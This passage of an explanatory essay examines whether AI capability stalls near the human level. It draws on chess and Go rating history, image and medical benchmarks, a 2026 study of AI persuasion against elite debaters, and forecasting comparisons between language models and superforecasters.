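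These figures imply that chess programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. Progress did not slow down at the human level. The highest human rating is 2,882, and a player that far below the best program of 2020 would expect to score about 2% of the points. (The comparison is rough, because the rating for 1957 has no clear source and programs and people mostly play in separate pools.)

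Go programs also kept improving after they passed the best humans. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates this to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. By October, a new version could beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. In StarCraft, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) reports "no particular end in sight" two years after programs reached a high professional level.

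AI crossed the human range much faster at classifying photographs, but the human standards were weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took the untrained level from five people who tried the task and the trained level from a single annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. Programs may not have overtaken people at all. Kolbeinn Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that allowed for photographs with several correct labels. In that study, the median person scored 99% on everyday objects and the best program scored 95%.

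In medicine, the way researchers score diagnoses can hide any room for improvement beyond expert level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* explains that the diagnosis counted as correct usually comes from pooling several experts' opinions, so a program that detected something they had all missed would be scored as wrong. However, many programs do not yet outperform people. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on 311,604 images, in which most did no better than human graders. The seven detected between 51% and 86% of cases.

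These crossing times exaggerate the width of the natural human range, because a beginner differs from a champion in practice as well as talent. If everyone had studied Go for ten years, the gap between the worst and best players would be smaller, and programs would have crossed it in less time. Still, the times are evidence against the idea that AI passes through the human range almost at once. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, though he adds that the crossing has taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He did not withdraw his claim about the space above humans, which can't be tested with crossing times.

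General-purpose models seem to be crossing the range of human ability in years rather than decades. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) uses technical and scientific tests to put people and language models on one scale. An average person scores 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, a domain expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was just above the skilled generalist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain expert a year later. GPT-5 scored 2.81. On this scale, the gap between an expert and a top performer is as large as the gap between an average person and an expert, which supports Hofstadter's view of Einstein.

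A single score hides how unevenly models are passing human levels. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates that models have passed even top performers in scientific knowledge and reasoning, although it warns that this may reflect broad recall more than an ability to do science. In the summer of 2026, the best models were only about level with skilled generalists at tasks that require a series of actions. In fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), they had probably passed the average person but not experts. A straight-line extrapolation has them passing the top human levels in 2027 and 2028, but the statistical model behind it sometimes converges on a different answer, which moves the dates by months or years.

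### What could keep machines close to the human level

Diminishing returns are the most general objection. In 2020, chess programs had a 676-point lead over the best human rating. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 rating points. A program level with the best human would then need about 12,000 times as much computing power to gain that lead, and 12,000 times as much again to double it. If drug design works the same way, machines might pass the best chemists and then improve too slowly for anyone to notice.

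Diminishing returns slow machine progress at every level, however, and do not create a barrier at the human level. Chess programs could keep gaining rating points at a steady rate because the resources that go into AI have also grown exponentially. If that growth ends, diminishing returns are a good reason to expect machines to improve more slowly.

Some systems, such as the weather, are too chaotic for any mind to predict far ahead. Sotala quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that this unpredictability fundamentally limits how intelligent any decision can be. Sotala replies that a limit can exist without humans being anywhere near it. Computer models, for example, give useful forecasts for more than a week ahead, far beyond what a person could manage by looking at the sky. A capable mind can also do well without long-range predictions by reacting quickly, as a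 good driver does in traffic.

Many tasks have a maximum score. Researchers proved in 2007 that draughts, like noughts and crosses, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, came close to perfect play and lost only a handful of serious games in more than forty years.

Written tests have a maximum score too, but it is usually a limit of the test rather than of the ability. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, and that tests designed to be difficult for years are now saturated within months. Real progress near a maximum can also look trivial. Someone who gets 95% of steps right will complete a hundred-step task without error about 0.6% of the time. Raising that accuracy by less than five points, to 99.95%, raises the completion rate to about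 95%.

Science depends on experiments, which intelligence alone can't speed up. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. A mind that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. It might save time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail or by learning more from each trial, but nobody knows how much. Yudkowsky's 5,760 insights a month would help a mathematician much more than a biologist who has to wait for cells to grow.

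Training on human data is a different kind of limit, because it applies to a method of building minds rather than to minds in general. A model that only imitates people wouldn't obviously surpass them, though it can to some extent by cancelling out their individual mistakes. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. But cancelling out individual mistakes can't correct those that all the players share, and 1,500 is only an average club player's rating.

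The version of AlphaGo that won 89 games out of 100 learned only by playing against itself, so human data did not limit it. The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can learn from millions of games without human help, but no such rules exist for writing a good constitution. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Models could therefore far surpass people in mathematics and programming while staying close to them in work that only people can judge.

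### Persuasion and forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that chess is unusual, and that at many other tasks chance causes much of the error and trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They were most confident that it would not outperform teams of people with simple automated tools.

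AI beat human experts in the best test of persuasion so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had paid time for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

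Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind it. Professional canvassers were 5.9 points behind the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each individual debater and lay persuader. The most persuasive person had an effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

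The AI won because it was fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to a human speed and length, the AI tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. This is direct evidence that removing a biological limit can raise ability at a task that matters, but it doesn't show that the AI chose better arguments than a champion debater. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

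The effects mostly wore off. Among people who answered again in September 2026, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

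These results refute the claim that trained people are already as persuasive as anything could be, at least in text. They do not quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, because most people wouldn't call changing one's mind about a policy or giving away a few pence acting against one's own interests. The debaters also worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text. A team with a library of ready-made paragraphs, the kind of simple tool Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, might match the AI's speed.

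Their prediction about forecasting has held up better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores language models and people on questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), adjusted for question difficulty. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Several models scored better than the median member of the public, who had been ahead of every model a year earlier.

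The true gap may have been wider, because GPT-4.5 was given prediction-market forecasts for half of the questions and mostly copied them (its answers had a 0.994 correlation with the forecasts). It had also never answered the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison depended on a chain of other models. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

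Professional forecasters were still ahead of bots in direct comparisons. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, put a team of its best forecasters against a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals won all four, although one lead was small enough to be due to chance. In May 2026 they were ahead of every individual bot on the platform's leaderboard. One bot came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in a tournament that spring, but only 54 of them had answered most of the questions, and it was 33rd among those too. Metaculus projects from a straight-line trend that simple bots will overtake the professionals around June 2027.

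Some papers claim that models already match superforecasters, but their tests mostly used past events, and information about the outcomes can leak into such tests.

If models do overtake superforecasters, they may not get far ahead. When an event has a true probability p, even the best possible forecaster has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). For a probability of 9%, that is about 0.08, close to the superforecasters' score. Nobody has measured whether most questions are that uncertain. If they are, superforecasters are already at the ceiling, but there is plenty of room above them if the outcomes depend mostly on facts that a better-informed forecaster could have found.

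### Where there is room above people

A machine's win over the best human shows that human ability was far from the ceiling only if the margin is wide, such as 99% of games rather than 51%. Machines exceed people by a wide margin in chess, Go and arithmetic, where a cheap calculator is millions of times as fast as any person. All three have exact rules, and machines can practise or check their answers without waiting for real-world results. Humans are also at least somewhat below the ceiling in persuasion by text, where an AI's immediate effect was about 1.4 times that of the most persuasive person, but nobody knows how much more is possible.

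Little room remains in draughts, or in naming everyday objects in clear photographs, except in the reliability that long tasks demand.

The best human performance so far can be below what humans could achieve. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) analyses 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and argues that AI has improved human play. Henrik Karlsson describes a similar change in Go after players gained access to Leela Zero, a free program whose reasoning they could study. Dedicated professionals had played both games for generations and still had something to learn. People are probably no closer to their limits in fields where feedback is slower and fewer people compete.

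Nobody has measured how far performance could exceed the human level in open-ended work such as scientific research, political strategy or running a company. Researchers would need a score that has no maximum and does not treat human opinion as the correct answer, such as how well a newly designed drug works in patients. They would also have to give people and machines the same data and the same number of experiments. Otherwise a machine could score higher because it had more resources, even if it used them no better than people did.
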